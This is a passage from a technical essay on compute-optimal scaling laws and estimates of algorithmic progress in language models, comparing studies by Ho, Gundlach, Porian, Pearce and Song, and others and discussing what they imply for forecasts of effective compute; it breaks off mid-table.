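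An allocation error of constant size changes only the coefficient. A developer who always uses twice the optimal number of parameters and half the optimal number of tokens needs about 16% more compute at every budget. An error in the allocation exponent always lowers the slope eventually, but a small one may waste little compute in practice. Under the original Chinchilla constants, a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter wastes about 4% of compute at 10^20 FLOP and 22% at 10^25.

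### What developers did in practice

The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers used. Developers seem to have followed Kaplan's rule only loosely. Most of the large models that Hoffmann and colleagues list were trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size, following the example of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020.

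The table applies the Chinchilla law to three of these models, estimating compute with the 6ND rule. MT-NLG is from Microsoft and NVIDIA. The last two columns compare the gain available from the best split with the gain that would have been available if the developer had followed Kaplan's rule.

| Model | As trained | Kaplan's rule at the same compute | Available gain, as trained | Available gain, Kaplan's rule |
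|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 510 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3.0 | 11 |
| Gopher | 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 720 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 3.9 | 13 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion parameters, 270 billion tokens | 1,070 billion parameters, 130 billion tokens | 6.3 | 17 |

All three models were smaller than Kaplan's rule recommends, so their developers wasted less compute than the formula implies. Kaplan and colleagues had observed that hardware constraints usually lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than is compute-efficient.

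Keeping the number of tokens fixed would still have become a serious problem at larger budgets. At 300 billion tokens, the data term is 0.25 nats, and adding parameters cannot reduce it. Even an infinitely large model would only reach the loss that the best split achieves with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. On a plot of loss against compute, this limit would look like a higher irreducible loss.

### How the wrong allocation exponent arose

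Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained why their results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues, who had used one schedule for all runs. That schedule was designed for very long training, so the learning rate had barely fallen by the time a short run reached its compute-optimal point. Short runs therefore ended with a higher loss than they would have with a schedule matched to their length, which made training on less data look less effective.

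Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found that it accounts for little of the discrepancy. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters at budgets from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. They first imitated Kaplan and colleagues' settings, then corrected them one at a time. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. Each row keeps the corrections from the rows above, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate after warmup.

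| Correction | Allocation exponent for parameters | Best tokens-per-parameter ratio across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten warmup for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Lower the learning rate over the length of each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.88 directly, then reduced it to 0.73 by estimating how much compute each run would have needed with a smaller batch. This is why the starting value of 0.835 is higher than 0.73. Porian and colleagues obtained 0.717 when they tuned the optimizer but left the output layer and warmup uncorrected.

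Three errors each account for about a third of the drop from 0.835 to 0.497:

- **Counting.** Kaplan and colleagues left out the output layer, which converts a network's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The recorded sizes of small models were therefore much too low, and the best size seemed to grow too quickly.
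- **Warmup.** During warmup, the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. The smallest models reached their compute-optimal point before warmup had ended, so they needed extra tokens to make up for the slow start. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.
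- **Optimizer settings.** With a fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens, compute-optimal training of a small model took only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each model size. Smaller batches also required AdamW to average squared gradients over a longer period.

The last experiment used a constant learning rate, so an allocation exponent near 0.5 does not require learning rate decay. Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer at 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured ratios close to that, but they checked their tuning runs and concluded that the effect was probably small. A second dataset, for which they did no new tuning, gave an exponent of 0.518.

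Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much more of the discrepancy to counting. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded the embedding parameters from model size because the trends then looked cleaner. If depth grows in proportion to width, the other parameters grow as the cube of width, while the embedding parameters grow only in proportion to it. Pearce and Song therefore relate the total N_T to the non-embedding count N by

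N_T = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

They put this into the Chinchilla law and generated artificial training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, which is about the range Kaplan and colleagues had covered. When they fitted a power law for the best model size as a function of non-embedding compute, the exponent was 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. The relation is not a true power law, because the local exponent changes with model size. With the refitted constants, it starts at 0.76, rises almost to 1 near 2 million parameters and then falls towards 0.51.

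An experiment with five tiny models, of 0.8 million to 4.6 million total parameters, agreed with this analysis. The same training runs gave an allocation exponent of 0.49 when counting all parameters and 0.74 when excluding embeddings. Using a single learning rate for all five models, instead of the best one for each, raised the exponent for total parameters from 0.49 to 0.58.

Both studies identify counting as a major cause, but they disagree about how much of the difference it explains. Pearce and Song's method weights very small models heavily, and most of the parameters in those models are embeddings, which may be why counting alone seems to explain the whole difference. Their artificial curves also cannot include the effects of a long warmup, because they come from a law fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. Porian and colleagues changed each setting in real training runs, so their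 breakdown is more convincing.

### Tuning errors that imitate a change of exponent

The errors in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments were largest for small models, because as scale increases, a fixed warmup becomes short relative to the run and the output layer becomes a negligible part of the network. But extrapolating the allocation exponent from those experiments led to errors that grow with scale.

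The same errors distort the scaling exponent. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small budgets but made little difference at large ones. Suppose the true compute exponent is 0.10, close to the value they fitted after tuning, and the reducible loss at their smallest budget is about 2.5 nats. An error that adds 0.5 nats there and nothing at their largest budget would raise the measured exponent to about 0.12. The badly tuned recipe would appear to scale better, although its loss would never be lower. Mistuned learning rates can also distort comparisons between optimizers this way.

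By contrast, the benefit of lowering the learning rate during training grew with compute, so the loss seemed to fall faster as compute increased. Porian and colleagues did not establish whether this would continue at larger budgets, so it could be a true change in the exponent or a gain that levels off.

The method of measurement can create an even larger difference in scaling exponents. Pearce and Song generated artificial curves from a law with a compute exponent of 0.155 or 0.178, depending on the constants. When they fitted these curves as Kaplan and colleagues did, with non-embedding compute and no irreducible loss term, they got exponents of only 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues reported for runs at a fixed batch size.

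A loss curve can look plausible despite such errors. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction of the original settings, poor tuning raised the loss, while leaving the output layer out of the count lowered the recorded compute. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the resulting curve almost coincided with the fully corrected one, even though its allocation exponent was 0.835 and the corrected exponent was 0.497.

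Extrapolation was a better check. A power law with an irreducible loss predicted the loss of larger runs well only for the fully tuned models. To test this, Porian and colleagues trained a 901-million-parameter model with 8 × 10^19 FLOP, about three times their largest previous budget. Its loss of 2.943 nats was in line with the fitted trend.

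## Historical estimates of algorithmic progress

Controlled experiments cover only a few changes at small scale, so researchers estimate progress across the field by comparing published models from different years and calculating how much less compute the newer ones needed to reach the same loss. The best-known estimate for language models is that better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. This estimate assumes that the gains are the same at every scale. Later experiments suggest that most of the total gain may come from improvements that grow with scale.

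### Adding time to the scaling law

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers about 400 language models from 226 papers, evaluated on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, three standard test texts. The dataset includes perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size for about 230 of the models. Of these, 103 were transformers, and most of the others were recurrent networks such as LSTMs.

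They then extended the Chinchilla law so that parameters and data become more valuable over time:

L = E + A/(N·e^(g_N·t))^α + B/(D·e^(g_D·t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the annual growth rates of "effective parameters" and "effective data". Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D when N and D are held fixed.

The preferred fit gives α = 0.068, β = 0.040, g_N ≈ 0.06 and g_D ≈ 0.90. The growth rates g_N and g_D add up to 0.96, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of about 2.6 each year. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median doubling time of 8.4 months for effective compute, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The data do not determine g_N and g_D separately, because a higher value of one offsets a lower value of the other.

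The 22,000x total comes from a slightly shorter doubling time of 7.8 months, which Ho and colleagues obtained by pooling their ten best versions of the model. Small differences in the rate compound into large differences in the total. Over nine years, a doubling time of 8.4 months gives about 7,400x, and the ends of its confidence interval give about 190x and 17 million x. Ho and colleagues also note that nothing in their dataset directly shows a gain of even 10,000x.

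### Where the method assumes scale-invariance

In this formula, the algorithmic multipliers depend only on the date, so a 2023 algorithm has the same advantage over a 2014 algorithm at 10^17 FLOP as at 10^24. The exponents α and β are also the same for every architecture and year. The fit can measure the size of the gain, but it cannot show whether the gain depends on scale.

This assumption is hard to check against the historical record because compute and algorithms improved together. Nobody trained a very large model with 2014 methods. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to separate the two contributions.

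They did try versions of the scaling law with different or changing exponents. To compare versions, they repeatedly left out one language model, refitted the law and predicted that model's loss. The table gives the lowest mean squared error for each version.

| Version | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | 0.0631 |
| Progress only through changing exponents | 0.0630 |
| Growing effective parameters and data, with separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 |
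| Growing effective parameters and data, with changing exponents | 0.0486 |
| Growing effective parameters and data, with constant exponents (preferred) | 0.0486 |

Ho and colleagues found that a model in which only the scaling exponents changed predicted no better than one with no algorithmic progress. When they also allowed effective parameters and data to grow, that growth accounted for most of the progress. They concluded that any change in the exponents had been small.

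This is a weak test. The changing exponents have the form α + r·log Y, where Y is the year, and the fitted values of r were about 0.001 to 0.01. If Y is the calendar year, log Y rises by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so even the largest r would change an exponent by just 0.00005. If Y instead counts years from about 2012, the exponents could have changed by up to 0.024, a large change relative to 0.040 and 0.068. Small values of r therefore don't show that the exponents were constant under either definition of Y.

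Their estimate for the transformer makes a similar assumption. This version lets transformers lower the loss by a fixed percentage but does not allow them a steeper slope. The fitted reduction was 4.6%. Because the fitted exponents are so small, this is equivalent to about 7.2 times as much compute at 10^25 FLOP, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

Ho and colleagues warned that some recent innovations might bring little or no benefit at small scale, and that their work does not show that a very small modern model could match a much larger one.

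### Selection bias

The extended scaling law also gives every developer the same algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that developers differ, and that they choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. This can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction:

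- If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes part of their algorithmic advantage to the data. The data exponent β comes out too high and the rate of progress too low.
- If developers with better algorithms can lead the field with less data, and therefore use less, β comes out too low and the rate of progress too high.

Whitfill simulated positive and negative correlations between algorithm quality and data, using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues. A true rate of algorithmic progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed algorithms vary between developers.

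Gains that grow with scale would produce the first kind of bias, because a developer with more data would benefit more from the same algorithm.

The size of the bias in practice is unclear. Controlled experiments have put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. As a first estimate, Whitfill suggests that the rate of progress could be overstated about ninefold. This factor applies to the annual growth rate rather than the total, so it would reduce the 22,000x total to about 3x. Gundlach and colleagues measured a larger gain than that, 7.9x over an LSTM, even for tiny transformers, so the full correction is implausible.

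A more likely reason for the low β is that Ho and colleagues' main fit omits irreducible loss, which lowers both β and the fitted improvement per year. The rate of algorithmic progress is their ratio, so it changes much less. Ho and colleagues also tried adding an irreducible loss and got similar exponents, but its fitted value for WikiText-103 was zero, so this result is weak evidence against the explanation. Whitfill notes that the two estimates of β could differ for many reasons other than selection bias.

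### Rebuilding the total from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to reconstruct the historical total from individual innovations. For the smallest models, they could account for very little of it. At the loss a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, they measured a gain of 7.9x over the LSTM. Even including published estimates for mixture-of-experts models (2x), better data (3x) and better tokenizers (1.6x), the total was only 76x.

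They then extrapolated their fitted scaling laws to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. The gains multiply, so the table gives each gain's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with compute divided by Kaplan's rule | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the best division of compute | 3.7x | 16% |
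| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The first two changes depend on scale and together account for 88% of the log gain. The row above the total combines the newer transformer components, which together give about 1.3x, with an assumed 2x for mixture-of-experts models.

The published coefficients approximately reproduce the scale-dependent part. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the Retro transformer's reducible loss is

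74.9·(1.3 × 10^22)^(−0.089) ≈ 0.81 nats

The LSTM's line, 39.7·C^(−0.067), reaches the same loss at about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 1,400 times the new method's budget. This is close to the published 352 × 3.7 ≈ 1,300, and rounding can explain the difference, since an LSTM exponent of 0.0665 would give about 2,200x and one of 0.0675 about 900x. If the calculation instead starts from an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain is only about 230x.

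Because Gundlach and colleagues divided compute well in their Retro transformers, their experiments give the combined 1,300x directly. They obtained 352x by dividing this by the 3.7x for Kaplan's rule. If developers did not follow that rule, some of the progress moves from the second row of the table to the first, but the total stays the same.

The scale-invariant row is more questionable. Gundlach and colleagues multiply gains in transformer compute by a gain in LSTM compute, but the two are not interchangeable. The LSTM's curve is shallower, so when a transformer's compute doubles, an LSTM needs about 2^(0.093/0.067), or 2.6, times as much compute as before to match it. Applying this conversion to the 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models, and using the modern transformer's own fitted line, gives a total of about 9,400x instead of 3,360x.

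Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data, tokenizers or many small innovations might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap to the 22,000x estimate. However, both totals are uncertain enough that the gap may not be real.

### How sensitive the total is

To match a 2023 transformer, an LSTM would need more than a hundred million times the compute of the largest one that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Extrapolating that far greatly magnifies any small error in slope. They tested this sensitivity by making the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% larger or smaller, a change of about 0.0065.

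| What stays fixed when the exponent changes | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| The LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP | 485x | 35,860x |
| The LSTM's coefficient | 17x | 2.16 million x |

The coefficient is the height of the line at 1 FLOP, so holding it fixed also changes the losses the line predicts within the experiment. At 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM's predicted loss would move by 0.7 to 0.9 nats, which the measured losses rule out. The first row is therefore more realistic. Its range still extends from about 45 times below Ho and colleagues' total to well above it, so the rough agreement between the two totals does not strongly confirm either.

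Both scale-dependent changes together remained the larger part of the gain in all these cases. The choice of irreducible loss mattered much less.

The share of historical algorithmic progress that depends on scale comes from extrapolation, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* overstates these results when it describes them as conclusive evidence that progress has mostly favoured large scales.

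### Advances that depend on compute

Sanderson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reviewing the literature. They estimated the gains from seven advances, mostly using results from the papers that introduced them, and judged whether each gain depends on compute. The largest gains were all compute-dependent: 20x to 50x for the transformer, 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts models, and 4.8x to 7x for sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some earlier tokens. Rotary position encodings and layer normalization, which they classed as independent of compute, each gave about 1.7x.

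These classifications depend partly on judgement. Sanderson and colleagues put multi-query attention in the compute-dependent group mainly because it makes large models more efficient to run after training, although its effect on training compute was roughly neutral.

Their experiments do not separate the groups cleanly either. The combined gain from three supposedly compute-independent changes fell from 3.5x for a model with about 50 million parameters to 1.8x for one with about 110 million. For sparse attention on the larger model, they report a gain of 0.96x and a loss of 3.418 nats, compared with the baseline's 3.542. By their definition, a method with a lower final loss than the baseline must have a gain of at least 1, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

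### How the reference method changes the rate

If a gain grows with scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method researchers use as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same algorithm but more compute each year. These models' gain over dense transformers is always 2x, so algorithmic progress is 0% a year by that measure, while their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year.

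The formula for compute-equivalent gain implies that the transformer's gain over the LSTM rises as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. With these rounded exponents, the gain then grows about 1.7-fold a year, close to their figure of 63% annual growth. All of this growth comes from larger budgets, since the algorithm doesn't change.

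The same effect may account for much of the progress since the transformer appeared in 2017. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 77x at 2017 compute budgets and, by extrapolation, over 1,000x at the larger budgets of 2023. A method that uses one set of exponents for both architectures could count this growth as a steady series of new algorithmic improvements.

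Other estimates of the transformer's gain do not settle the question because they apply to different tasks and compute budgets. Sanderson and colleagues' estimate of 20x to 50x comes from translation models trained with about 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues attribute an estimate of 60x to Ho and colleagues, whose own estimate is 7.2x. The 60x figure seems to be a translation result from Hernandez and Brown that Ho and colleagues quote.

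Measured rates can also depend on the target level of performance. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision*, estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image classification halved. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84% and only 0.67 months for 88%. Taken literally, the last figure means that the required compute fell about 250,000-fold a year, which is not credible as a general rate of progress.

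If new methods helped large models more, we would expect faster progress towards harder targets. But the same pattern would also appear if a target were near the best accuracy of the time, because the first model to reach it may have needed an extreme amount of compute, making the next one look far more efficient.

### Better data

Neither historical estimate of total progress clearly separates better algorithms from better training data. In Ho and colleagues' preferred fit, over 90% of the growth in effective compute comes from effective data, which includes higher-quality data and more efficient use of data. This share is unreliable because the fit does not determine the two growth rates separately.

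Training data can greatly affect scores on the benchmarks Ho and colleagues used. They cite an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data, without increasing its total size, cut a model's WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change was equivalent to nearly four years of progress. The WikiText benchmarks consist of Wikipedia articles, so the improvement on other kinds of text was probably smaller.

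Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their 3,360x total because they considered estimates of its effect too uncertain. They cite a large comparison of training datasets in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency, although the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. A 3x gain from data and a gain of about 1.7x from tokenizers, the highest estimate, would multiply to about 5x, which would explain most of the 6.5-fold gap between their total and Ho and colleagues'.

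Patel and Han go further in a September 2026 article titled "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data". If they are right, experiments that compare optimizers or architectures on a fixed dataset miss the main source of recent gains. Gains from data could be scale-invariant or scale-dependent, and Bansal and colleagues' translation experiments included data changes of both kinds. Gundlach and colleagues also cite work by Sorscher and colleagues in which carefully selecting training examples made the error fall faster than a power law.

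### Annual rates

The table converts the main estimates into annual rates, where 2 means that the compute needed to match the reference halves every year.

| Source | What the rate compares | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, main fit | Compute needed for a given loss, across published models | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | Compute later models needed to match GPT-2, Megatron-LM or Gopher | 1.7 to 4.1 |
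| Gundlach and colleagues, reconstruction | All the innovations in their total, relative to an LSTM, as budgets grow | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, one unchanged algorithm | Mixture-of-experts transformers, relative to an LSTM | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, one unchanged algorithm | Mixture-of-experts transformers, relative to a dense transformer | 1.0 |

The difference between 2.7x and 2.1x a year partly reflects the choice of dates. Gundlach and colleagues spread their total of 3,360x over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, the same period they assign to Ho and colleagues' 22,000x. But their total starts in 2014, the date of the earliest model in the dataset with known training compute. Spread over nine years, it would be about 2.5x a year.

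The direct comparison measures how little compute later developers need to match an older model, which is different from progress at the frontier. A developer who is catching up already knows the target is achievable and can copy methods that worked. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained to imitate a stronger model, so their figures leave out one of the least compute-intensive ways to catch up.

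Newer estimates use benchmark scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That rate reflects both more compute and better algorithms. The paper's separate estimate of algorithmic progress is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

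A higher rate of progress on benchmarks does not necessarily mean that pretraining is improving faster. The capability scale includes models that reason at length before answering, and their scores also benefit from post-training and extra inference compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Ho and colleagues' earlier figures measure pretraining alone.

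## What each answer implies for forecasts of effective compute

Most forecasts of AI capability multiply projected compute by a historical annual rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, this method still works when compute stops growing. If the gains came mostly from using the same algorithms with larger budgets, the historical rate makes the forecast much too high.

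### Forecasts that multiply compute by algorithms

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects from the research institute Epoch AI, uses a software efficiency S, the number of effective FLOP that one physical FLOP is worth. A larger stock of effective compute lets AI automate a larger share of work tasks. Software efficiency grows according to

(dS/dt)/S = θ·S^(−φ)·I^λ

where I is spending on software research and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra spending helps, and a positive φ makes improvements harder to find as they accumulate. The size of the training run does not appear, so the same S applies to a run of 10^20 FLOP and to one of 10^28. Epoch AI lists this among the model's limitations.

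The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, also multiplies training compute by software efficiency in its AI Futures Model, with the present-day training process as the reference method. The original version used measurements of "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, to estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The second-quarter update revised the model and shortened the timelines slightly.

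The time horizon measurements come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and has its own forecasting model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of its two key uncertainties. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the model projects that software efficiency will increase by a factor of between 10^3 and 10^8 by 2035.

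Some direct evidence supports treating algorithms as a separate multiplier. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. If algorithms only multiply compute, plots of time horizon against training compute should be parallel lines on log-log axes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95% after an adjustment for how well each model divided its compute between parameters and data. But both families are modern transformers, so the result doesn't show whether the slope changed when developers switched from LSTMs to transformers.

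### Six years of compute under three assumptions

Suppose the compute of the largest training run grows fourfold a year for three years and then stays fixed for three more. A forecaster has measured algorithmic gains of 1.71x a year and has to predict effective compute at the end of the six years.

If gains are constant across scales, researchers keep finding improvements worth 1.71x a year after compute stops growing. This assumes they can work just as productively without more compute.

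An exponent gap can produce the same measured rate without any new ideas if developers keep using the same transformer and the forecaster measures its gain relative to an LSTM. With Gundlach and colleagues' exponents of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, that gain grows 1.71-fold with each fourfold increase in compute and stops growing when compute does.

If gains shrink with scale, improvements worth 1.71x a year in small experiments are worth less in the largest runs. In the optimizer benchmark where the speedup fell from 1.4x to 1.1x, the largest models got 28% of the small models' gain, measured on a log scale. If every improvement shrank that much, the largest runs would gain 1.16x a year.

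The table gives physical and effective compute relative to the start.

| | Physical compute | Constant gains | Exponent gap | Shrinking gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 3, when compute stops growing | 64 | 320 | 320 | 100 |
| Year 6 | 64 | 1,600 | 320 | 160 |

Constant gains and an exponent gap give the same results for the first three years, so a forecaster cannot tell them apart using a record of frontier models from a period of steady compute growth. By year 6 the results differ fivefold. If gains shrink, a forecaster who relied on small experiments would predict 1,600, ten times the true figure.

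In the exponent-gap case, effective compute measured against the transformer itself would be 64 in both year 3 and year 6. Either reference gives the right forecast if the forecaster also uses it to convert effective compute into capability. Treating the 1.71x a year as a rate of discovery is a mistake.

The size of the exponent-gap effect is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year, which would raise the estimate from 1.71x to 1.87x. If compute grows fourfold but the exponents come from the speech experiments, the estimate would fall from 1.71x to about 1.3x.

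A mixture of these cases is more realistic than any one of them. Gundlach and colleagues' scale-invariant changes since the transformer together give a gain of 2.6x, or 1.17x a year from 2017 to 2023. At that rate, three years without compute growth would still bring a gain of about 1.6x. Including their highest estimates for better data and tokenizers would raise the three-year gain to about 3.6x, so the forecast depends heavily on improvements in data.

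### Whether a compute slowdown also slows algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues argue that energy shortages, chip supply or regulation could slow algorithmic progress substantially by limiting compute. They conclude that current growth in AI capabilities may be more fragile than most people assume.

A slowdown could have this effect even if every improvement were scale-invariant, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues model the algorithmic multiplier A as

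dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find faster. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments and training each keep a fixed share of total compute. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of time horizon too.

If compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI projects, the model predicts that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

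In the six-year example, this model also lowers the forecast for constant gains. If λ is 1 and experiment compute stops growing along with training compute, algorithms improve by about 1.9x instead of 5x over the last three years, and effective compute reaches about 600 instead of 1,600.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts when a limit applies only to the largest training run. If algorithmic gains are the same constant factor at every scale, algorithms can keep improving at the old rate as long as experiment compute keeps growing. If better algorithms change the scaling exponent, the gain grows with the size of the run, so capping the largest run stops that growth, however many experiments researchers run.

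One objection to Whitfill and colleagues' forecast is that researchers may be able to substitute labour for compute. When Whitfill and colleagues include both inputs in an appendix, a compute slowdown has its full effect only if growth in the research workforce also slows.

Evidence from recent models also counts against a complete halt. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about the same training compute. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, and the article estimates an improvement of 2x to 5x a year from the comparison. More training compute cannot explain that progress, but better data and post-training may explain much of it, since the estimate uses a benchmark score instead of pretraining loss. The article also notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and considers better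 data the more likely explanation.

### Whether small experiments can find what works at scale

Researchers with little compute may never discover an improvement whose value appears only in large runs. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the most important advances have been of this kind. His article, written for Epoch AI, presents the results of his work with Sanderson and colleagues to a wider audience. He estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain and says that developing and validating them took large amounts of compute.

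The history of those advances does not support the claim about development. The transformer, mixture-of-experts layers and multi-query attention, three of the main examples, first appeared in experiments of around 10^19 FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of a current frontier run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the experiments in the original transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on a machine with eight GPUs.

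The experiments that Josephson describes also do not test compute dependence. They used a single model size, about 165 million parameters, so they cannot show how a gain changes with scale. Multi-query attention is the only compute-dependent advance for which he reports a result from these experiments. It mainly saves memory when a trained model generates text, so its training loss reflects little of its value. Engineers can also calculate the memory saving for a large model without training one.

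A gain that grows with scale can also be easy to see in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues' transformers were already about eight times as efficient as LSTMs at 10^15 FLOP. In such cases, small experiments show which method is better but underestimate its advantage at larger scales.

Gains are harder to forecast when a method has no advantage in small runs. Suppose a new method matches the old one at 10^20 FLOP but raises the compute exponent from 0.093 to 0.098. It would provide a 2.1x gain in effective compute at 10^26 FLOP, yet an experiment at 10^20 would show no advantage. Researchers could detect the higher exponent by fitting carefully tuned runs over a range of smaller budgets, although a difference that small is difficult to measure.

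Reinforcement learning may be a more extreme case. Many recent models learn to reason by attempting problems with checkable answers and being rewarded for correct ones. If a model almost never succeeds, training has little to reinforce. Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), therefore expects gains from this method to grow with scale, but he knows of no conclusive measurements. Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 this way would probably have been a waste of time.

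The opposite error, expecting small-scale gains to hold at large scale, is at least as relevant to optimizers. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Tillman gives the example of filtering out low-quality training data, which one study found helpful at small budgets and harmful at very large ones.

Josephson also discusses a reply from Tom Davidson of Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though researchers now run fewer experiments near frontier scale. Josephson answers that leading laboratories' "small" experiments may use dozens or hundreds of H100 GPUs, far more compute than most outside researchers have.

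Barnett's data partly support both Josephson and Davidson. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for each original paper. Among the innovations that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Experiments have therefore become much larger in absolute terms, as Josephson says. But frontier training compute grew 4- to 5-fold a year, so the experiments became a smaller fraction of a frontier run, as Davidson's argument requires.

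Barnett counts only the successful experiments reported in the paper that introduced each innovation. Failed attempts and later tests at larger scale could have used much more compute. His figures show how much compute it took to publish an idea, which may be less than a developer needs to test it before risking it in a frontier run.

### Whether large developers gain more than small ones

According to Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms have improved efficiency by a factor of tens of thousands for frontier developers, but by much less for small developers. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to ten years of hardware progress.

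Their fitted lines show how the comparison depends on the unit. The table extrapolates these lines to two developers, one smaller and one larger, who both switch from LSTMs to modern transformers. It expresses the compute gain in terms of the transformer's budget.

| Developer's budget (FLOP) | LSTM's reducible loss (nats) | Transformer's reducible loss (nats) | Loss saved (nats) | Compute gain |
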